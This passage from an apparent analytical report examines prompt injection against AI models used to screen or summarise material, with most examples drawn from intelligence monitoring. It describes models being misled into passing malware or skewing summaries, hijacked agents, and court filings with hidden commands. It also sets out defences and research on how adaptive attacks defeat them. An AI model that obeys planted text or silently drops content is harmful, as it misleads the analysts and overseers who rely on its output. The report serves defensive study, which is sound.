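| Cheaper model 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Cheaper model 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper model 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper model 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |
| Frontier model 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier model 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier model 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |

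Adding twenty comments cut the first model's detection rate from 90% to 67%, but the average across all seven models fell only from 68% to 67%. With 1,000 comments, five of the models detected more scripts than they did with none.

The first model's 90% is strange because it could take in only 376 kilobytes of a script, the least of any model, and 33 of the 100 scripts were larger than 3 megabytes. To reach 90%, it must have flagged at least 23 or so of those 33 after receiving no more than about an eighth of each. It may have been inclined to call everything malicious, which the test could not detect because it included no harmless scripts. If so, the comments may have removed that inclination without defeating any real analysis, although the customer's script gets through either way.

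### Why size mattered more than persuasion

Cloudflare reports that the models caught only 53% of the scripts when the comments made up less than 1% of a file, compared with 67% when there were no comments. When the comments made up more than a quarter of a file, the models caught 98% to 99%. According to Cloudflare, a small proportion of comments nudges the model towards "benign", while a large proportion reveals the attempt to mislead it.

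But the comments' share of a file also depends on the file's size. Twenty comments make up a large part of a very short script but almost none of a 5-megabyte one. The group below 1% must therefore contain mostly big files, and the models did badly on big files whatever the comments contained.

| Size of script | Scripts | No comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94% | 94% | 99% |
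| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 71% | 65% | 64% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70% | 70% | 73% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 18% | 14% | 12% |

Weighted by the number of scripts in each row, the overall rates are 67% with no comments, 65% with one and 67% with twenty. A few comments therefore made almost no difference to the same hundred scripts, and most of the drop to 53% probably comes from which scripts were in that group. Comments may have helped a little in the largest files, where the rate fell from 18% to 12%, or about two scripts out of 33.

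Size has this effect for two reasons. First, a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. The largest window in the test held 2.8 megabytes, so no model could receive a whole script of more than 3 megabytes, and the researchers cut the long ones to fit. If they cut the harmful lines, "benign" was a reasonable answer about the rest. Second, the harmful code was diluted, because many of the big scripts consisted almost entirely of widely used code libraries with a few harmful lines among them. Cloudflare reports that models overlooked code for sending stolen data out through Telegram, a messaging service, even when it was within the window.

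A comment saying that a script is safe can count against the script, because it comes with the evidence against the script and honest programmers have little reason to write one. Padding the script with common libraries does not have this drawback, because many honest programs contain the same libraries.

Padding, like a code word, can defeat a model that is doing exactly what its operator asked. It is not prompt injection, because it contains no instruction and makes no claim. A message of a few sentences has no room for padding, but the contents of a seized phone or a year of email can easily exceed what a model can process at once, even if the owner never thought about language models. An agency that cuts such material to fit may lose the important part.

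When a script contained 1,000 comments, two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer. If the surrounding software blocks a script only when it receives a clear verdict, a garbled answer lets the script through. One model caught 68% of the scripts when the 1,000 comments were in English and 82% when they were in Russian, and it described the Russian comments as a sign of manipulation. A surveillance model that responded the same way might rank innocent people's messages higher because of the language they use, though the test did not measure this.

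Cloudflare recommends deleting comments from a script before giving it to the model. This works well for software because a program runs the same way without comments. An intercepted message has no comparable part that an office could safely delete.

### Advertisements, job applications and research papers

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, has collected instructions aimed at AI agents from live web pages. The collection includes the first observed attempt to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer, according to a summary in OffSeq's *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild*. The advertiser, much like the Cloudflare customer, needed a model to let the material through.

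One of the few estimates of how common such attempts are comes from job applications. Search Engine Journal cites a May 2026 study of 196,682 résumés in which roughly 1%, or about 2,000, contained hidden injections. At that rate, about 100 of the 10,000 messages the monitoring office collects each day would contain planted text. The real number is probably far lower, because job applicants, unlike most people under surveillance, have heard for years that software screens them.

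In July 2025, Shogo Sugiyama and Ryosuke Eguchi reported in Nikkei Asia that researchers had hidden instructions in preprints (papers posted publicly before peer review) telling AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. The real examples that Collu and colleagues tested did not work, so the researchers who hid them may have risked their reputations without benefit. Those researchers could not tell whether the instructions worked, because authors do not learn whether a model wrote a review or what it would have written without the hidden text.

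### Court filings

Courts have produced the best-documented cases. In July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group in a Connecticut court without a lawyer, filed a motion with instructions in tiny white type on the white page for any AI model that processed the document to agree with it. The court noticed that the filing had more blank space than Elliott's others. After the judge, Walter Spader, demanded an explanation, Elliott hid jokes and a video link in later filings.

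Spader's decision of 6 August, quoted at length in Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026), bars Elliott from filing electronically. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text did not affect any ruling, but Spader held that "the wrong lies in the attempt". For *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, 404 Media's reporters downloaded the filings and found the hidden text themselves. They also asked ChatGPT to rule on the motion. It ruled against Elliott and, when asked, replied that it had noticed the instructions and ignored them.

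Elliott told 404 Media that the text was an "audit" to find out whether the court was using AI. Spader did not believe this. But a surveillance target might plant text for that purpose, and care more about detecting the use of AI than about getting a favourable summary.

Brazilian courts do use language models on filings, and they have found many more attempts. *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), issued on 5 May by CIJMG, the judicial research centre in the state of Minas Gerais, warned judges about hidden prompts and said that rulings on them were still scarce. A week later a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, fined two lawyers over the practice, and by October hidden prompts had reached both of the country's top courts.

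| Court | Month in 2026 | What the hidden text asked for | How it came to light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour court, Parauapebas | May | A superficial reply that left the documents unchallenged | The court's AI tool, Galileu | Fine of 10% of the claim, about US$16,000 |
| São Paulo state courts | May | Free legal aid and an urgent order | Judges using AI tools under supervision | Fine of ten minimum wages |
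| Superior Court of Justice, criminal appeal | September | A reading in the defence's favour | Not reported | Referral to the bar and prosecutors |
| Supreme Court, appeal | September | A ruling that allowed the appeal | Not reported | Fine of two minimum wages |
| Supreme Court, criminal trial | October | Refusal of every command given to GPT | The court's security software | Fine of R$5,000 |

The details come from Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, Sampi's *Fraude com IA em ações judiciais faz Justiça punir advogado em SP* (2026) and Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026), which promotes a company's detector. Some of the growth must come from courts checking more closely. In June the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, asked them to screen documents and record incidents, and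 the Superior Court of Justice now has attempts noted in the case file.

The last case in the table is the closest to surveillance, because a person the state was prosecuting stood to gain from misleading the state's AI. The defendant was on trial over the 8 January 2023 attacks on Brazil's government buildings (Maia, 2026, *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*). The defence lawyer's filing had the hidden command in its header (Bernardes, 2026, *Moraes multa advogado por comando oculto para influenciar IA do STF*). If the command had worked, the model would presumably have refused to process the filing, and the staff would have noticed.

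The lawyer denied knowing about the text, but the court rejected this. The excuse could be true in another case, because a lawyer who reuses a template from the internet may copy a hidden command with it. Similarly, people constantly forward messages, so a monitoring office that finds planted text in one cannot assume that the sender wrote or noticed it. Macia (2026) reports in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* that the lawyer in the earlier Supreme Court case admitted the strategy and blamed "anguish". The judge, Cristiano Zanin, denied using AI to write votes. In another case, the Superior Court of Justice fined a municipality whose appeal contained a hidden command, so government bodies try this too.

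These cases provide little evidence about whether a model would have followed the injected instructions. Lee and Wood (2026) point out in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* that the attempt failed in Connecticut because no model was processing filings, and in Parauapebas because Galileu's screening stopped the text before the model processed it. Screening was fairly easy because the text was white on white, and software can compare what a page displays with what the file contains. A plain text message has very little formatting that could hide an instruction, so an injected one is more likely to be in full view among ordinary sentences.

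### Injection as a defence against hackers

Defenders also use prompt injection against an intruder's AI. Tracebit, a security company, sells decoys called *canaries*, such as a fake password that no honest employee has a reason to open, which set off an alarm when opened. In July 2026 it added a short text meant to stop an intruding AI agent. Cox (2026), in *Context bombs*, presents this as a step beyond detection. The text contains a request that the model's developer trained it to refuse, such as one about biological weapons. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, explains that a model that encounters such a request stops following its existing commands.

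Tracebit (2026) tried many candidate texts on an agent doing routine jobs in a small simulated system. It then planted the best ones in a cloud account built to look like a company's, with about 300 resources and ten routes by which an intruder could take control. Across 152 attack runs with five leading models, agents gained administrator control in 57% of runs without the planted text and 5% with it, Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Tracebit says context bombs can derail AI cyber attacks*. The effect is much larger than any in Cloudflare's test, probably because a refusal is easier to provoke than a wrong judgement, though Tracebit has a product to sell and could practise on the models it tested.

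If planted text made a surveillance triage model refuse to process a message, the message would get no score. Software that puts unscored messages at the bottom of the list would then hide it as well as a low score does, but software that sends them to a person would draw attention to the sender. An agency would need a rule for unscored messages even if nobody attacked it, because people under surveillance sometimes discuss weapons, and a model may refuse such material without any planted text. Schneier notes that the technique works only on models with guardrails, and expects more attackers to run models without them. An agency that runs its own model could also use one without guardrails.

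Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) had already shown a more aggressive version in *Cybersecurity AI*. Replies from a malicious web server hijacked the AI tools attacking it and could give the server's owner access to the attacker's system. An intelligence agency that used AI agents to break into computers would face the same danger.

### What investigators and former officers expect

Nico Dekens, a Dutch specialist in investigations using publicly available material, published a warning titled *When the Source Attacks Back* on 31 August 2026. Dekens (2026) argues that a source once had to convince an analyst, but can now influence the tool that selects, translates and ranks material before the analyst sees it. The summary may include names, dates and a confidence score, yet omit the one post that contradicts the rest. Dekens expects the harm to build up slowly, with an analyst losing two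 hours, then a day, before a team starts collecting information on the wrong person.

Liav Caspi, formerly of the Israeli army's cyberwarfare unit, told Defense News that a hijacked chatbot was like "having a spy in your ranks". Like David C, he advises limiting what an AI assistant can reach. Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the US Air Force, told the publication about many attacks on Ask Sage, whose software lets the US Army control which data its AI models can access, and said that the company had stopped all of them.

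These are informed judgements about what is likely. Neither Dekens nor the people in the Defense News article describe an injection that succeeded against an intelligence or military system. Caspi and Chaillan founded companies that sell protection. Dekens draws on experience to describe how investigators work, but gives no data on how often sources plant instructions.

### Why the lack of intelligence cases says little

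None of these cases involves an intelligence agency. That is not reassuring, because a successful attack on an agency would become public only if someone there noticed it and the agency or an insider then revealed it.

Judges have reasons to publicise the injections they find. Filings are usually public, the other side is entitled to see them, and Spader wrote that without a sanction the practice would continue. An intelligence agency that announced an injection would confirm that it had intercepted the message and used a model to process it, and would give others a hint about what misleads the model.

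The agency may not notice an injection. *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026), the June guidance to Brazilian courts from the National Council of Justice (CNJ), warns that a summary can look impartial after a hidden instruction has contaminated it, and that human review can become a formality where volume is high. The attempts that people catch tend to have left something odd, such as the blank space in Elliott's motion or the thousands of comments in the Cloudflare script. Known cases therefore overstate how clumsy attackers are and how often they fail.

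The absence of public reports is weak evidence that no injection has succeeded. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each successful injection has a 2% chance of becoming public within a few years. If ten had succeeded, the chance that none had become public would be about 82% (0.98^10). Someone who initially thought zero and ten successes equally likely should, after seeing no reports, put the chance of zero at only about 55%.

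The lack of public reports is still weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Insiders do talk, as they did about Unit 8200's language models, and a spectacular failure would be hard to keep quiet. Few people under surveillance know enough to try, and Elliott's filing shows that even someone who suspects an AI reader can be wrong. Police forces and prisons are more likely than intelligence agencies to produce a public case, because the defence can usually obtain the original of any message used in a prosecution and compare it with the summary. Nobody will make that comparison for a message that the model scored too low for anyone to open.

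## Tests of defences

The monitoring office can try to detect an injection before the model receives it, make the model less likely to follow it, or limit the damage if the model does. Researchers have tested defences of each kind, often by counting how many times a misled model used a tool. It is easier for a program to check whether a model sent an email than whether a summary left out an important sentence. Many of the best results therefore concern action attacks, although output attacks are the greater risk to an office that only sorts and summarises.

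### Detecting injections

A detector flags text that seems to contain an injection before the main model receives it. The simplest kind looks for known phrases, as the filter in the log study did. David C advises against relying on lists of phrases, because people can reword an instruction in endless ways.

*Known-answer detection* uses a second language model to check collected text for injections. The software tells this model to repeat a random string of letters, then gives it the text. If the text is harmless, the model should return the string. If the text contains an injection, the model will probably follow that instead, and the software flags the text because the string is missing. One version, DataSentinel, uses a model trained to be especially easy to mislead, so that injections make it fail the test more reliably.

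Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* that an injection can make the bait model return the secret string, because both are in the same input. They wrote injections that did this and still misled the main model. DataSentinel caught between 1% and 13% of them on six of seven tasks, and 53.5% on the seventh, summarisation, which its developers had used in training. The special training backfired because it made the bait model follow injections more readily, including these.

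*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's internal state, rather than its output, to detect prompt injection. Each layer of a model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the numbers that one layer of Llama 3.1 8B produced at the end of each text, using 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 into which they had inserted an instruction. They compared the classifier with eight other detectors. The table shows average results for five of them.

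| Detector | False alarms | Missed injections |
|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| PromptArmor | 1.3% | 45.9% |
| PIGuard | 0.7% | 70.2% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 10.4% |
| PromptGuard | 40.3% | 8.7% |
| ProtectAI | 10.1% | 75.9% |

DataSentinel flagged every document in two collections of long documents, and these accounted for all but a few of its false alarms. PIShield takes about 0.03 seconds per text, so it could check the office's 10,000 daily messages in under six minutes. It also caught nearly all the injections that researchers had adjusted to evade it.

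The classifier would probably raise false alarms much more often in an intelligence office than in the test. The clean texts in the test were mostly encyclopaedia passages, stories and exam questions, and the classifier learned to recognise instructions in general. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it may flag data that legitimately contains instructions, as intercepted messages often do. It might also miss planted false information that contains no instructions.

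A detector helps against an attempt to hide a message from a monitoring office only if a person then looks at the flagged message. If the office blocks the message, nobody reads it, which is what the sender wanted. An email assistant, by contrast, can safely block a flagged message, which stops an action attack.

### Marking the collected text

Developers can also mark collected text to help the model tell which words are data. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes several ways to do this. *Delimiting* puts a symbol before and after the text. *Datamarking* inserts a symbol throughout the text, and the operator tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. An attacker can imitate a closing symbol, as in the forged log entries, but a mark that runs through the whole message is harder to escape.

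*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a later version that inserts a special token every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. This roughly doubles the number of tokens in the marked text. The total increase is small for an assistant whose input is mostly its own instructions and the user's request, but an office that summarises long transcripts would have to process almost twice as many input tokens, because nearly all its input is untrusted.

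Marking can reduce both action and output attacks, but in the log study, tags were far better at protecting labels than summaries from false claims of authority.

### Turning text into images or speech

In *Render Before Reading* (September 2026), Zhang, Baroian and colleagues tested a different kind of mark, which was to show text to the model as an image. Developers teach models to follow instructions mostly with text, and use images mainly as things to describe, so the researchers suspected that a model would be less inclined to follow an instruction in an image. They gave six models pairs of conflicting instructions, one typed and one in an image. The models followed the typed one 2 to 300 times as often, although they followed instructions in images almost perfectly when there was no conflict.

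Pictionary is a defence that converts all untrusted text to black letters on a white image. In one test, models answered questions about a document that contained an injected instruction to use a tool. GPT-5.4 mini followed the instruction 75% of the time when it was text and never when it was an image. The rate fell from 17.9% to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 98.2% to 55.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In another test, GPT-5.4 mini followed three harder injections 82.1% of the time without a defence, 64.3% with DataSentinel, 32.1% with a program that rewrites documents to remove injections, and 3.6% with Pictionary. These injections were not tuned against each defence. In separate tests with attackers who could adapt, protection varied widely between models.

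Converting the documents to speech had a similar effect. The researchers recorded them in a synthetic voice and gave the recordings to two audio models without a transcript. The injections worked on GPT-Audio-Mini 27.3% of the time as text and 1.3% as speech, and on Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus 50.5% of the time as text and 15.8% as speech. Under attack, the models still answered more than 90% of the questions about the documents correctly.

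When an office transcribes a phone call for a language model, any spoken instruction arrives as text, the form in which models are most likely to follow it. Giving the recording to an audio model is not reliably safer, because developers train some of these models to follow spoken instructions. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness with images. After they trained three models on harmless instructions in image form, injections in images worked 13 to 19 percentage points more often. Showing models untrusted text as images could therefore become a less effective defence as developers teach models to use computers by looking at the screen.

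Converting text to images can also reduce accuracy. Two of three models did 9 to 10 percentage points worse at a programming task in which one wrong character can ruin the answer. An analyst would face the same problem with phone numbers, bank account numbers and unfamiliar names. Scanned pages and screenshots are already images, so the method adds no protection for them. With PDFs, the office would have to make an image of the page itself, because an image made from the extracted text would make hidden sentences visible to the model.

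All of these tests counted an attack as successful when the model used a tool. They did not measure whether planted text in an image could lower a score or distort a summary. A model has to take in the contents of an image to be useful, so a false claim might mislead it about as well in an image as in text.

### Training, and what it does to a translation

Training a model to rank instructions by source, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-Mini, makes it less likely to follow instructions in collected text. SecAlign, a related method, shows a model two responses to the same contaminated input, one that does the operator's task and one that follows the injection, and trains it to prefer the first.

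In a June 2026 study, Hermon and colleagues distinguished skipping a planted sentence from processing it as ordinary text. They tested SecAlign and three other defences. ISE and ASIDE change how the model represents tokens from data, and DefensiveTokens adds a few specially computed tokens to the input. The table shows what happened to the planted sentences when the researchers added each defence to Llama 3.1 8B. A response can both follow a sentence and process it, so the rows do not add up to 100%.

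| Defence | Followed | Skipped | Processed as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |

DefensiveTokens and SecAlign both nearly stopped the model following injections, so an ordinary test would rate them as almost equally good. But DefensiveTokens made the model skip more than half of the planted sentences, and SecAlign made it skip about a quarter. None of the 48 combinations of models and settings in the study did well on both measures.

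For an analyst who needs a faithful translation, each of these defences replaces one kind of error with another. If a suspect writes "delete the photos", a defended model may leave the line out, and the analyst will have no reason to check the original. A genuine request fits the conversation around it, so models may skip it less often than they skipped planted questions, which had little to do with the surrounding text. Models skipped nearly 30% of the planted sentences that came with an order to ignore earlier instructions, but processed most of those without one correctly. A defence that drops whatever looks like an attack could therefore help a sender hide a passage from the analyst.

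Further training can make a defended model less likely to skip text it should process. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign version further on 2,894 pairs of responses, which taught it to process a planted sentence rather than skip it, and to skip it rather than follow it. On document editing, which this training left out, the share of skipped sentences fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the model still followed about 1%. An agency that runs its own open model could do the same with text in the languages and slang it collects.

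The study also gives a rule for when a system should drop a suspicious passage. Let α be the probability that the passage is an injection, `C_sec` the cost of the model following it, and `C_fid` the cost of losing a passage that was harmless. Keeping the passage costs α × `C_sec` on average, and dropping it costs (1 − α) × `C_fid`. Dropping is therefore better when

`α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)`

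If losing a harmless line from a translation is nine times as bad as a hijack, the office should drop a passage only when it is more than 90% sure it is an attack. For a model that can send money or email, a hijack may be nine times as bad as losing a harmless line, and the threshold would then be 10%.

The rule assigns no loss to correctly dropping an injection, but in intelligence work the injection is evidence, so dropping it is a loss. If dropping a passage incurs a loss of `C_fid` whether or not someone planted it, dropping is better only when α × `C_sec` is greater than `C_fid`. An office that considers the two errors equally bad should then never drop anything.

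Hermon and colleagues also tested models with tools, in 252 scenarios where the planted text asked the model to use a tool that the attacker controlled. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never used the tool. But the task required them to process the planted text, and they ignored it in 47%, 27% and 33% of cases respectively. All three would get a perfect score on a security test that counted only use of the attacker's tool.

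### Limiting what a misled model can do

The office can safely keep a suspicious passage if it takes away the model's power to act on it. David C reports a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. The sender of an intercepted message has no right to search the agency's archive, change a case file or send email from its network, so the software should block the model from doing any of these things while it processes that message. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary software because they do not depend on how the model interprets the text.

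*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that enforce a similar principle: untrusted input must never be able to trigger an action with harmful consequences.

In the simplest design, the *action selector*, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results. In *plan-then-execute*, the model fixes the steps before it receives any untrusted text. If an analyst asks it to summarise last week's calls from one number and send the summary to a colleague, the software records three steps: find the calls, summarise them and send the summary to that colleague. An instruction spoken in one of the calls cannot add a step or change the recipient.

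The *dual LLM* design, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses one model that has tools but never receives untrusted text, and another that processes the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the second model's answer under a label, which the first model can pass to a tool, but the first model cannot read the answer. *Code-then-execute* extends this design, and its best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. The model with tools writes a short program for the task, and the program calls the other model whenever it needs to process untrusted text. CaMeL also tags each piece of data so that software can check whether a tool call may use it. Another design, *context minimisation*, deletes the user's request once the system has acted on it, which helps mainly when the user is the attacker.

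The sixth design, *map-reduce*, is the most useful to an office that summarises messages in batches. A separate model processes each message and returns only a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary software, or another model that receives only those answers, combines them. An instruction planted in one message can corrupt the answer about that message, but it can't change what the analyst learns about the others. This is one of the few defences that definitely help against output attacks. The office loses detail, however, because a yes or a number conveys much less about a conversation than a paragraph does.

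Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved some guarantees for designs of this kind by comparing each agent with an imaginary twin that runs the same plan under the same restrictions, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. An agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that its twin would not also leak. An agent is secure however its model responds to an injection if software permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use, and does so before the model receives any untrusted text. The proof, which Dongol checked with the program Isabelle, assumes that each injection produces one tool call and that the agent fixed its plan in advance, so it does not cover agents in which the model chooses each step as it goes.

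Removing an agent's permissions protects data only if it happens early enough. In one example, an agent reads an untrusted email, then a secret, and only then gives up the ability to send messages. An injection in the email can make the agent send the secret before it gives up that ability. In another example, a user approves a reply to an email, and the software treats this as permission for the next message the agent sends. The injected instruction makes the agent use that permission to send private data to the attacker, and the reply is never sent. Tying the approval to the exact text of the message prevents this.

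Restrictions like these would stop most attempts to extract data from the office or to send a tip-off, but they can't restore a fact that a model left out of a summary. In the analyst's three-step plan, the injected call can't stop the summary from reaching the right colleague, but it can change the summary's contents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own example, in which an assistant emails someone's schedule to their boss. An injection in the calendar can't redirect the email but can rewrite its contents.

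The software in these designs checks which steps run and where the data goes. It does not detect an injection that makes the model leave a meeting out of a summary, because the steps and the destination are unchanged. Dongol says that under the dual LLM design an injection can only corrupt an answer. That limit is reassuring for an assistant that handles bank transfers, but less so for an intelligence office, which uses the model to get answers.

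### Checking what comes out

Omissions also escape checks on the model's output, though such checks are among the strongest defences against leaks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues put three secrets, including a password-like token, into the instructions of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another program tried to extract them by sending ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, using the replies to rewrite its best attempts.

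The defences that relied on the chatbot resisting, and a filter on incoming messages, all failed. The incoming filter gave way after 39 rounds, tags around the user's text after 84 and ranked instructions after 247. Only output filtering held. Before a reply reached the user, ordinary software checked whether it contained any text from the secret instructions and blocked it if it did. The researchers found no leak in 15,000 attacks, by their count. (They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000.)

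Deep and colleagues explain that the filter has only a few secrets to look for, although there are endless ways to ask for them, which also makes the result narrow. They scored leaks by searching replies for exact matches, much as the filter did, so a reply that got past the filter could hardly have counted as a leak. They acknowledge that both searches would miss a secret that the chatbot paraphrased, encoded or spelled out letter by letter. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that tests AI systems for security, and the paper recommends Swept AI's tools.

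The monitoring office could use such a filter to keep informants' names, case numbers and analysts' searches from leaving its network. The filter could not catch omissions, because it would need a list of what every summary ought to contain, and anyone who had that list would not need the summary. As a partial check, software could list the dates, phone numbers and names in a transcript that the summary left out. But a good summary also leaves out most of them, so the list would be long and an analyst would soon stop reading it.

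### Second readings and records of origin

Another way to catch an omission is to process the same message with a second system. Suppose the office puts tags around its messages, but its model still omits 15% of those that contain false claims of authority. If the office adds a second model that is equally easy to mislead, and the two fail independently, both will miss 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%, of these messages. If the same messages mislead both models, the share stays at 15%. Injections that work on one model often work on others, so the true figure is probably between 2% and 15%.

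The two readings should therefore differ as much as possible. One model could receive the original language and the other a translation, or one could receive text and the other an image. A keyword search would make a good third reading, because no instruction can change what it matches. The staff would then open any message that one reading ranked high and another ranked low. They can open only 200 a day, so each extra reading leaves fewer places for messages selected by the others. A convincing lie could also mislead both models.

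Records of origin help once someone suspects a problem. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designed a system that keeps such records for public agencies that use language models to help assess grant applications. For each incoming application, the software computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It then strips out invisible text and odd characters, hashes the cleaned version, and records both hashes. It reports anything that resembles an injection instead of silently removing it. Secure hardware signs a record of the model, scoring rules and input that produced each assessment. Bicakci reports no test of the design, and stresses that the record shows only that the approved process ran, not that the assessment was right.

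For intercepted messages, such a record would let an auditor or a court compare a summary with the exact text that the model received. It could also help reveal omissions if the software tracked which messages each sentence of a summary came from, since this would show which messages were not used. An analyst could look through the unused messages from a batch of fifty in a few minutes, but the list for the 9,800 messages that nobody opens each day would be too long to review.

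### An injection attempt as a lead

An intelligence office can learn from injections, which most organisations only want to get rid of, because whoever writes one believes that a machine is processing their messages. When a detector flags a message, the office could move it up the list instead of blocking it.

This would be worthwhile with PIShield's published error rates. If all ten of the group's messages contained an injection, the detector would flag nearly all of them, along with about 50 harmless ones. Roughly one flagged message in six would come from the group, compared with one in 1,000 of the whole day's traffic, and the flagged messages would take up about 60 of the staff's 200 places. The idea would fail at the 4% false alarm rate of the best PDF detector, because harmless messages alone would more than fill the 200 places.

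Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that training a model to resist injections can make it report fewer of them, so the detector should be separate from the model that scores or translates the material.

David C advises organisations to keep enough records to spot suspicious activity, perhaps including all of the model's inputs and outputs. He expects attackers to need several attempts, so early failures can reveal them. The archive of collected material may already contain a monitored group's failed attempts. Once an analyst finds one injection, searching the archive for similar wording could uncover earlier versions and perhaps other people who used them.

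A flagged message is weak evidence about its sender, who may only have forwarded it or may simply object to being watched. Once people know that the office gives flagged messages priority, the group could flood it by planting injections in hundreds of harmless messages.

### The intelligence agencies' own advice

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents with five partners from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The partners are the NSA and the cybersecurity arms of the four allied signals intelligence agencies, so five of the six agencies behind the guidance are, or are part of, organisations that intercept communications.

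The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. It advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until methods for testing them mature. It also recommends starting with small, clearly defined tasks and putting the ability to undo mistakes ahead of efficiency.

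The guidance covers nearly every defence described above. Under the guidance, developers should give each agent the fewest privileges its task requires, rank its instructions by source, and filter incoming text for injections, though such input controls can only partially mitigate the risks. Agents should show where the key parts of their answers came from, and organisations should check important facts against several sources or have agents check one another's work. An agent that is unsure should stop and pass the matter to a person. Agents should not be able to change their own logs, and deleting records should require a person's approval.

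The text is meant for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and does not say whether the agencies apply it to their own classified work. Taken literally, it would rule out agents that process intercepted messages, which are among the most sensitive data. The CIA plans for officers to manage teams of AI agents, and the NSA is pushing to adopt AI faster. Both are hard to reconcile with the text unless the agencies believe that their own safeguards are much better than the ones they recommend to others.

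The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is also mainly about actions. Its example of prompt injection is a phishing email that gets an agent to download malicious software. It says a person must approve any high-impact step, and the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which steps those are. Giving a message a low score would not normally count as high-impact, so a triage model could set aside 9,800 messages a day, including all ten from the group, without asking for approval.

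## Tests against attackers who adapt

Suppose the monitoring office tests a new defence with 100 injections that researchers have published, and the defence stops them all. The test covers only those 100, and the monitored group may write a different one, then another if that fails. Researchers call the office's kind of test *static* because nobody changes the injections after seeing how the system responds. Static tests are common because they take little effort to run and their results are easy to compare.

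*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that results from static tests can mislead because most defences judge whether a text looks or behaves like an injection. The attacker controls the text, so they can keep the request and change whatever the defence looks for. Training a model on example injections has the same weakness if the examples cover only a few styles.

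One study tested seven defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, first with fixed injections and then with programs that observed the model's behaviour and revised the injected text. For each defence, it recorded the success rate of the most successful attack of each kind. Averaged across the defences, these rates were 21.7% for fixed injections and 41.8% for revised ones. Some of the increase may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed injections ran on 420 cases and the revised ones on a "vulnerable subset" of 40.

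### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap. The researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. The defences change the prompt, train the model on example attacks, use a separate detector, or rely on a secret that the attacker does not know.

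Every attack used the same loop, in which the attacker proposed some texts, scored them against the defended system, kept the best and used them to write new ones. The attacks differed in who or what wrote the texts.

| Kind of attack | Where new text comes from |
|---|---|
| Gradient-based | A program with a copy of the model calculates which token changes would make the wanted output more likely |
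| Reinforcement learning | A language model writes attempts, and training reinforces whatever scored well |
| Search | A language model receives earlier attempts, their scores and the system's responses, and rewrites them |
| Human | More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes |

Attack success rates exceeded 90% against most of the 12 defences, although most of their developers had reported rates near zero. One of these defences was MetaSecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, the training method that did best in Hermon and colleagues' comparison. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% with fixed injections to 96% with injections found by search.

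The next table gives results for an assistant with tools in 80 scenarios. The search could make up to 800 attempts in each.

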